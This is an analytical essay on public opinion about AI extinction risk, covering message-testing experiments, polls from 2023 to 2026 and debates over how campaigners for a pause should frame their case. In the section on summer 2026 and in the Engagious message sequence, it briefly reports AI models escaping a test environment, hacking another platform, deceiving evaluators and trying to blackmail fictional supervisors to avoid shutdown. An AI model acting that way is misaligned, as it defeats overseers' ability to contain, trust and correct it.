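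Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase (0.80) among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had learned something and revised their beliefs. But an hour with one persuasive speaker can also make newcomers more confident than they should be, and the survey results don't show which happened. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement grew from 73% to 85%.

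The people in this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their mean estimate on arrival was about 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question, without the clause about companies proceeding unimpeded, gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Harvard undergraduates had also seemed much less worried than this audience. Only about 40% of those surveyed in 2024 agreed with the global-priority statement, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The results therefore apply to people who were already worried, and hardly at all to sceptics.

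The second set of answers came straight after the talk, when the arguments were fresh and some people may have felt they ought to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later. The speaker co-wrote the paper and is president of the institute whose message it evaluates, so he had an obvious interest in a good result. The questions and counts are simple enough that this need not have distorted them much.

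The pattern among newcomers is encouraging for MIRI's strategy, because Duleba never expected to convince most experts and wants to reach lawmakers and voters who have never thought about the subject. But it is poor evidence that bluntness works, because everyone in the hall heard the same speaker make the same case. Finding out whether a milder talk would have persuaded them less or more would take an experiment that randomly assigns people different messages.

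## Three experiments on how people respond to extinction warnings

Three studies published between April 2025 and March 2026 compare the extinction message with other messages about AI, which the Harvard survey could not do. The studies measured different things, which people who cite them often miss.

A person can believe that AI might cause extinction without feeling concerned, just as many people accept that a large asteroid could hit the Earth without worrying about it. Someone who is concerned may still oppose a particular policy, perhaps because they expect a ban at home to help China. And someone who supports the policy in a survey may never sign a petition or write to a politician, let alone change their vote. A campaign for delay mostly needs policy support and action, but it can change people's beliefs or level of concern without producing either.

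All participants answered before September 2026, when staff at AI companies publicly warned that the technology they were building might kill everyone. Some who found extinction far-fetched may think differently now.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

One of the oldest objections to the extinction case is that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. They thought most of the signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Existing systems, they argued, were already hurting people and were sure to worsen inequality and help governments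 and companies restrict freedom. They wanted those problems to come first. They accepted that extreme risks should be discussed but did not want them to dominate the discussion, and they doubted that a society that neglected present risks would manage later ones any better.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of this objection. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, registering their plans in advance to avoid picking a flattering analysis afterwards. Each participant read a random selection of news headlines. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw ones about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All then rated their concern about various AI risks.

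The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but concern about present harms did not change. It should have fallen if extinction stories distract people. Participants also worried much more about the present harms than about extinction. Because participants were assigned headlines at random, the headlines must have caused the rise, and with so many participants, a large drop in concern about present harms would almost certainly have been detected.

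In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. She was right to include "automatically", because her participants saw a few headlines once, whereas someone who follows the news might see extinction warnings every week for years. A rating scale also lets people say they are worried about everything without having to choose between concerns.

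Attention is scarcer in politics and philanthropy than in surveys. A survey respondent can give every risk the top score, but a legislative committee that spends its one hearing of the month on superintelligence cannot spend it on discrimination in hiring. Schumer's question about the probability of doom took up Senate time that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan would have used differently. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI faces the same choice. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns in these settings. Someone could investigate this by comparing hearing agendas, newspaper coverage and grants from before and after the 2023 statement. The answer might go either way, because alarm about extinction may also have brought people and money into AI policy that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated.

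The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* restated the objection after the warnings of September 2026. It argues that speculation about AI escaping human control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told. Its main example is Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. This claim about how readers think fits badly with Hoes and Gilardi's result. The objection is much stronger as a claim about policy, since a worldwide ban on training more capable systems would do nothing about a targeting tool already in use. People who worry about both kinds of threat need two sets of demands, and can reasonably disagree about which to press first.

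PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised a march with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms, and reports that the two groups attended in equal numbers. It considers this a great success because people worried about AI ethics and those worried about AI safety have historically opposed each other.

### Eighteen messages compared

Even if warnings of extinction do no damage to other causes, they may be bad at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they are. They accept that AI could cause loss of control and human extinction, and they want the public to demand rules to prevent this. But they worry about AI's low salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI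 below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages in a poll of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This forces people to make trade-offs, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call nearly everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the broad order.

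Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the wording matters little for this theme. Weapons of mass destruction came third and appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that extinction came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

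A message can come last in this kind of contest and still be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, so they could not measure whether the extinction messages had any effect. The wording may also matter more than their averages suggest. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. Respondents chose the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. With only three extinction messages, one or two unpopular ones could have lowered that theme's average too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

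The most serious limit is that respondents only judged messages and did not have to act on them, and people can be quite wrong about what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said gentle, polite messages about climate change would motivate them. When the researchers tested this on 350,000 people, urgent messages did better, and so did messages about floods near people's homes. The result raises doubts about Trippenbach and colleagues' method, though the finding about floods fits their advice to talk about things close to home.

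Their best evidence of what people do, rather than what they tell pollsters, comes from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. However, news of a teenager's death would raise searches on almost any subject, and a person can support a moratorium without ever searching for "AI extinction".

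### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail for three psychological reasons, none of which their poll tested directly.

Their first explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing view of the world and minimise or reject whatever reminded them. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention, but most of them then dismiss it. Much has been written about the theory, but the evidence for it is weaker than their summary suggests. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had repeated a well-known experiment on reminders of death and found little sign of the expected effect.

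The evidence on AI also fits this explanation poorly. Participants who read Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, although the theory implies that they would push the thought away. In the message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction, though both involve mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves attribute the surge of public interest in 2025 to the suicides of teenagers. People evidently respond to some messages about death. The theory could still be right about action, since frightened people may feel more concern and do nothing, but nobody has shown this for AI.

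The second proposed barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and most people's guesses fall far short. Psychologists have found this bias repeatedly since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a scenario like *AI 2027*, which depends on AI systems speeding up the development of better ones, feels unrealistic to the public and so is easy to dismiss.

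The bias is very well supported, but its connection with extinction messages is a guess. The bias could explain why people think the danger is remote and so feel no urgency, but not why they would doubt the danger altogether or decline to act after accepting that it was close. A campaigner can also avoid the problem by describing what AI systems did last year and what they do now, which doesn't require listeners to extrapolate.

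The last barrier is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced a superintelligence taking over, though a parent can easily imagine losing a child. The memory effect is also well established, but remembering a message is very different from acting on it.

There is somewhat better evidence that abstraction is a problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than stories about statistics. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was set in the future, while all the others came from news reports. So a danger that has not yet happened can feel personal if the writer describes one of its victims, which campaigners warning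 of extinction rarely do.

Nuclear war is a clear counterexample to the argument, because it threatened everyone and still drew huge numbers of people into politics. In 1983 the film *The Day After* changed American opinion by showing what such a war would do. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger real, and that many millions of people remembered cities destroyed in the Second World War. That may explain the early movement against nuclear weapons. But by 1983 more than half of Americans had been born after the war, and the film seems to have given many of them a picture of nuclear war that they could not have got from memory. If so, the barrier is real, but a good enough story can overcome it.

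### Willingness to act in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, tried to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, it said that majorities tell pollsters AI concerns them, but few people campaign about it. The lab proposed to present people with different potential harms and record what they said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting might not work outside it.

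The lab reported its trial in March 2026. It had registered the design beforehand and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms, of which it tested eleven. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a founder of technology companies, gives some of the scores for willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
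| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction (lowest of the eleven) | 14 |

The strongest harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled every other harm against it. Such scores would show the order of the harms and their relative distance, but the gap between 14 and 100 could correspond to either a large or a small difference in what people do. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study.

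Suppose that 25% of people would sign the petition without reading anything, and 30% would sign after reading about environmental damage. Environmental damage then adds five percentage points and scores 100. A harm that scored 14 would add 0.7 points, so 25.7% of its readers would sign. Although the two scores are 86 points apart, only about 4 more people in every 100 would sign after reading about environmental damage than after reading about the other harm. If each participant read about one harm and the lab split the sample evenly, about 315 people read about each. With groups of that size, the signing rates for two harms would have to differ by about 7 percentage points to confidently rule out chance. Questions about intentions, which people answer on a scale, can reveal smaller differences. The order of harms with similar scores is therefore much less certain than the gap between the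 top and the bottom.

Warnings about job loss did worse here than their first place in the American test would suggest. The difference in country may explain part of this. But Trippenbach and colleagues had already noticed in their focus groups that people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely connected the risk with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A test that asks people to choose between messages would not detect this, because someone can find a warning about jobs very compelling and respond by retraining. Social Change Lab likewise found that job loss was the first harm people raised without prompting, although it was far from the most effective at making them act.

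Anger was the only emotion recorded in the trial that predicted action; anxiety, fear and fatalism did not. Concern for other people and a sense that the harm was happening now also predicted action. The lab could randomly assign texts but not feelings, so people already inclined to protest may simply have been angrier. If anger does cause action, a message that presents extinction as something that may happen to humanity, with nobody responsible, is at a disadvantage. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, usually accuse particular companies of recklessly gambling with everyone's lives. A text like that might produce more anger than a general description of extinction, and campaigners can learn little from the low score about how well it would work.

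News can also change the ranking. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to make fake nude images. The insider warnings of September 2026 could plausibly have had a similar effect on anger about extinction, but only if people saw the danger as near and as somebody's fault.

Most surprisingly, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This is probably because people can picture machines that are built to kill and commanders who may lose control of them, whereas a text about extinction often asks them to accept the outcome before they understand how it would come about. The result is encouraging for campaigners because it suggests they can make people worry more about extinction, even if a text that names it may be a poor way to do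 so. Getting people to act is a separate matter.

### Which harm to mention first

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends that campaigners open with a more immediate concern. The author takes the danger of extinction seriously, wants people to keep working on it, and credits the extinction message with winning over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. But the author thinks the message is the wrong way to build public pressure. Industry lobbyists are strongest while an issue is technical and obscure, and politicians stop listening to them only when enough voters care. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* agrees that a broader base of support may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

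The post supports this by comparing PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to the protesters because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. The protest was apparently the march PauseAI UK held with Pull the Plug, in which case not all 300 people came because of extinction risk.

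According to the same post, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Since frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, they may have delayed it more than any campaign about extinction has. It is hard to say how much they delayed it, because a developer who loses in one county can often build in the next, and only some of these data centres would have trained frontier systems.

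Some campaigners want to keep extinction in the message but put it last. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a sequence that, according to the firm, works with American men and women across the political divide. The speaker begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and dehumanisation, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The speaker finally turns to catastrophe, starting with people who use AI to cause mass harm or seize control and ending with AI that threatens humans on its own.

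The sequence leads up to demands for government testing, mandatory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls, none of which is a moratorium. Engagious therefore has evidence about how to win support for guardrails, but an audience that accepts guardrails because of concerns about jobs and privacy might well reject a worldwide halt.

The main objection to opening with nearer harms is that it hides the real reason for the demand. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who wants faster AI development, makes this objection in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and he cites as an example a large British study, apparently Social Change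 Lab's, which came out the same month as his article. A campaign that switches to the best-scoring message can therefore expect its opponents to cite the same research as proof of bad faith.

Ng also thinks the public already greatly overestimates the environmental harm data centres do. If he is right, the top-scoring message is also the hardest for campaigners to defend. Campaigners who sincerely believe the harm is serious can honestly say so, but those who think it is minor and raise it only because it scored 100 are misleading people.

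Soares similarly complains about allies who talk of milder dangers. The LessWrong post replies that people who start with one harm can learn about others. A parent who pays attention to AI companions may realize that nobody can make these systems completely safe for children, and then ask what that implies for other uses of AI. Presenting true concerns in a particular order is not in itself deceptive, and Engagious's sequence does reach the danger from AI itself. The charge of concealment is fair when a campaign wants a worldwide ban because of extinction risk but never mentions extinction.

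Campaigning on a substitute reason also has a practical weakness. People who oppose AI because of their jobs may be satisfied with retraining, compensation or a tax on automation, and neighbours of a data centre may be satisfied if it moves. A government could grant all of these without slowing frontier development, and the campaign would then lose most of its supporters before it got the delay it wanted. People who joined because they feared extinction would have no reason to settle for these concessions.

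Nearer harms can lead to broader laws. The post's main example is Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to the negative effects of online content. Public anger at first concerned what children saw on social media, but the Online Safety Act gave a regulator wide powers over how platforms work, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The author argues that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would be useful against both present and catastrophic harms, so a campaign about children could help build the institutions that frontier AI needs, but admits this is unproven. The Act makes platforms take precautions and has not stopped anyone from developing a technology, so it is a better precedent for regulation than for a moratorium.

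AI-enabled warfare may be the opening topic that requires the least compromise from campaigners. The Nation ranks it above every other present harm, and a campaigner can move from autonomous weapons to the loss of control over more capable systems without changing the subject. In Social Change Lab's experiment, a text on warfare also raised concern about extinction more than a text on extinction did. But that result is about fear of extinction, and readers who become more afraid may still want only a treaty on weapons.

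## Public concern from the 2023 open letters to the insider warnings of September 2026

Campaigners whose warnings of extinction move few people today may hope to do better later, expecting the public to worry more as AI systems become more capable and the danger seems less like science fiction. Campaigners who believe this can wait while researchers do quiet technical work. For the plan to succeed, both stated concern (the fear of AI that people report to pollsters) and the salience of the issue would have to rise as AI improves.

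### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The reasons in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control of civilisation. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

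In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed. They agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but the statement did not demand delay, and a company could support it without slowing down. The earlier pause letter had demanded delay, though not mainly because of extinction. Yudkowsky's TIME article, published between the two, came much closer to the full extinction case.

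Many Americans were already worried. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The previous question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the pause letter, which might have alarmed people, but YouGov got almost the same result when it asked again in a modified poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% said AI posed risks to humanity.

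Despite this concern, AI still ranked low as a political priority in the five-country survey of June 2025. After three years of prominent warnings, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing.

Accounts of that survey conflict. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, ran it, and according to some reports, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it was holding steady at around 60%, and their account is the one to trust because the data are their own. The 67% and 36% figures appear in polls by other firms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, covered by Futurism, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. In a YouGov survey from late 2024, covered by MarketingProfs, 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race. Somebody may have mistaken these for a single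 trend, although the questions differ and the lower figure came first.

"Steady" is also a loose description. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a British government survey from 2023 and their own from 2025. The two surveys covered different populations, so comparing them could easily miss a moderate rise or fall.

### The summer and September of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither company knew at first. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions other reports of models that violated their instructions during tests, tried to deceive evaluators or, in simulations, tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

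On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Common Dreams, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, proposed a more specific measure, a law requiring AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database so that academics, auditors and rival companies could warn of anything dangerous.

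The most widely heard warnings came in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on the main training stage of new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

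On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for deliberately pacing AI's gains in capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him within days, but President Trump soon called the fears a hoax. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already acknowledged the danger by signing the 2023 statement, but in 2026 they also said that development should go more slowly.

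Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council on 5 October. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, which could end in extinction. His request was surprisingly tentative given that belief. He said that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier", so that computer scientists have time to improve their methods for controlling the most advanced models. Soares, who dislikes warnings of extinction followed by small requests, would presumably have wanted him to ask for more.

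### What the pollsters asked

Two polls get quoted most often as signs of how the public reacted. YouGov surveyed Americans for Yahoo News in October 2025, and the British firm Public First surveyed them for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay. Between these, the magazine The Argument polled registered voters, and Lakshya Jain presented the results. Set beside the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 2023, they look like this:

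| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| October 2025 | YouGov, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |

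SmarterArticles takes the last figure as proof that the September warnings moved public opinion. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and agree that AI poses risks to humanity, while denying that extinction is likely. So the ten-point difference between YouGov's figure and Public First's may be due entirely to how the questions were worded. Counting only people who called the risk significant (20%) or almost certain (17%) lowers the September figure to 37%, and concern then seems to have fallen.

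The Argument's result is an even stronger reason not to compare these polls. The Argument also asked what was "likely", but its figure was about half of YouGov's from eight months earlier. Nothing that happened in those months could plausibly have reassured a quarter of the country, so the gap probably arose because The Argument polled voters instead of all adults and asked about extinction instead of AI destroying humanity.

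Long-run comparable data on opinions about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Data update*. The best available come from YouGov's question about the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024. Chance would not easily produce that last fall of seven points in samples of 1,989 and 1,110 people. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI and got 41%, which is consistent with concern rising again but doesn't establish that it did.

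Between 2023 and September 2026, stated concern about AI ending humanity rose clearly among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The national figure must also have risen unless moderates became much less worried, which seems unlikely. The increase came after a dip, and most of it could have happened before Coxon resigned.

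Support for delay depends on wording just as much. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, Public First found 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who did not know. The difference probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than a reaction against the September warnings. Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing for the sake of significant benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, presented it as a way to ensure safety.

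Slowing AI development has more public support than stopping it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey from the same week in which most people wanted slower development and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows down too. Much of the support for slowing down predates the warnings. In May, 71% thought that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

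Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, polling over 2,000 people in each country. Across these countries and the United States, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent, according to Irtafax. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for safety. These results suggest that a government considering a moratorium would not have much to fear from its voters. They cannot show whether the September warnings had any effect abroad, because Public First had no earlier round to compare them with.

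### Attention without priority

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only three points, from 36% in August to 39%. This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but with 1,277 respondents the rise could easily be chance.

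Gallup's test of salience is the most demanding, because it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category for the advancement of computers and technology drew 1% of respondents in August and September 2026, or about ten people in a survey of about a thousand, and a smaller share from May to July. The September survey began a week before Coxon resigned, so it is a poor guide to whether the warnings changed anyone's priorities.

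People who named the war in Iran or high prices as their main issue may still have cared about AI, but AI did not do much better when people could name two issues. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. Roughly two-thirds of the 6% therefore did not expect AI to cause extinction and must have had other reasons for ranking it so high, perhaps jobs or data centres. The poll was taken before the September warnings, so The Argument would need to repeat it to find out whether the insiders persuaded any of the 25% to make AI a priority.

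Three weeks after the warnings, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. People were more worried about petrol and energy (74%), food (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%). Concern about energy prices had been 43% in January, before the war with Iran. People may worry more about petrol than AI partly because drivers see the price of petrol themselves, while hardly anyone outside the industry has watched an AI system escape from a test.

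In November, TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, covered whether to regulate frontier models, with Aaron Scher making MIRI's usual case against building superintelligence. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This finding matters for persuading politicians, who tend to ask researchers whether campaigners are exaggerating.

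Evidence about the wider public is thinner. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys in mid-November and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. But one was a Pew survey from June, and people can dislike AI without fearing extinction. Internet search data could help show whether people stayed interested, but the data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected end in 2025. The autumn evidence is consistent with the public keeping its opinion of AI but going back to worrying about prices.

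### What moved opinion

Advances in AI capability do not by themselves explain changes in public concern. YouGov's measure of extinction concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though AI systems improved enormously over that period. Semafor likewise describes two years of improving attitudes toward AI in polls by Gallup and Bentley University. That trend ended only in 2026, when the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%.

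Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Their concern rose little over the next three years, even as far more capable systems came out. Concern among younger adults kept climbing, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%. They may simply be worried about finding work.

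Capability could still matter indirectly, since a weak system cannot break out of a test environment and into another company. On this view, the public ignores gradual progress and reacts when a system does something alarming. The journalist Stephen Witt, for example, wrote in The New York Times that models breaking out of their containers and attacking other computers had convinced him of the need for a global pause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed national security leaders before the summer's incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced their answers.

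Most incidents pass unnoticed, however. The News International's *New research reveals rising levels of AI anxiety across the US* cites a count of AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and few people could name any of them. Even the July break-in was not debated nationally until September, when Coxon and others were citing it. According to IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, fear of extinction took over public discussion when Coxon resigned.

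One man's resignation attracted more attention than a letter from 1,100 of his colleagues. He gave up his job over the danger, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. In all six countries Public First surveyed, people leaned towards thinking that AI staff sincerely believed their own warnings. But only about half of Americans thought the AI leaders were sincere, and Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect a marketing ploy.

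The insiders brought an existing argument to a much larger audience. Years of campaigning and research had already made it familiar to them. Hubinger had been a researcher at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. No poll can measure how much this earlier work contributed, but a resignation over human extinction would probably have made little sense to journalists in 2015. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot explain everything that happened that month.

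The split between liberals and conservatives is the strongest evidence against any explanation that relies only on what AI systems did. Both groups saw the same technical progress and incidents, but only liberals became more worried about extinction. The division seems to have started before September. In a March YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Trump had embraced the AI industry by then, and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already trust. Later in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

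The partisan gap is narrower on some questions. Public First found that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Both groups preferred a pause to continuing, Trump voters by 44% to 40% and Harris voters by 58% to 28%.

Some of the rise probably has little to do with extinction. The behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno told The News International that fear of a machine takeover exists, but that most people care far more about their pay and the cost of utilities. Concern about other harms was also growing. In an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans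 angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People who have come to resent AI companies over electricity bills may be more willing to tell a pollster that AI could end the human race. The anger may be the most useful of these changes for campaigners, because it was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, expects the fear to fade as people gain experience with AI. He told Politico that the results fit a classic technology panic, because in every country but Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. The American data so far do not support his prediction. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. In the YouGov survey of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned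 about extinction, compared with 36% of the public as a whole.

### Speaking early or waiting

Based on the polls, campaigners have little reason to wait for the public to believe them. Nearly half of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI in April 2023, before most had heard a serious argument for the risk, and the figure fell before it rose. But the public gave AI a low priority before the September 2026 warnings, and three weeks after them many more Americans were very concerned about food and energy prices than about AI in the economy.

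Public concern about a danger does not reliably grow as the danger does, either. Climate scientists have been documenting the worsening effects of climate change for decades. Yet when Gallup asked voters in October 2026 how important 11 issues were to their vote, climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

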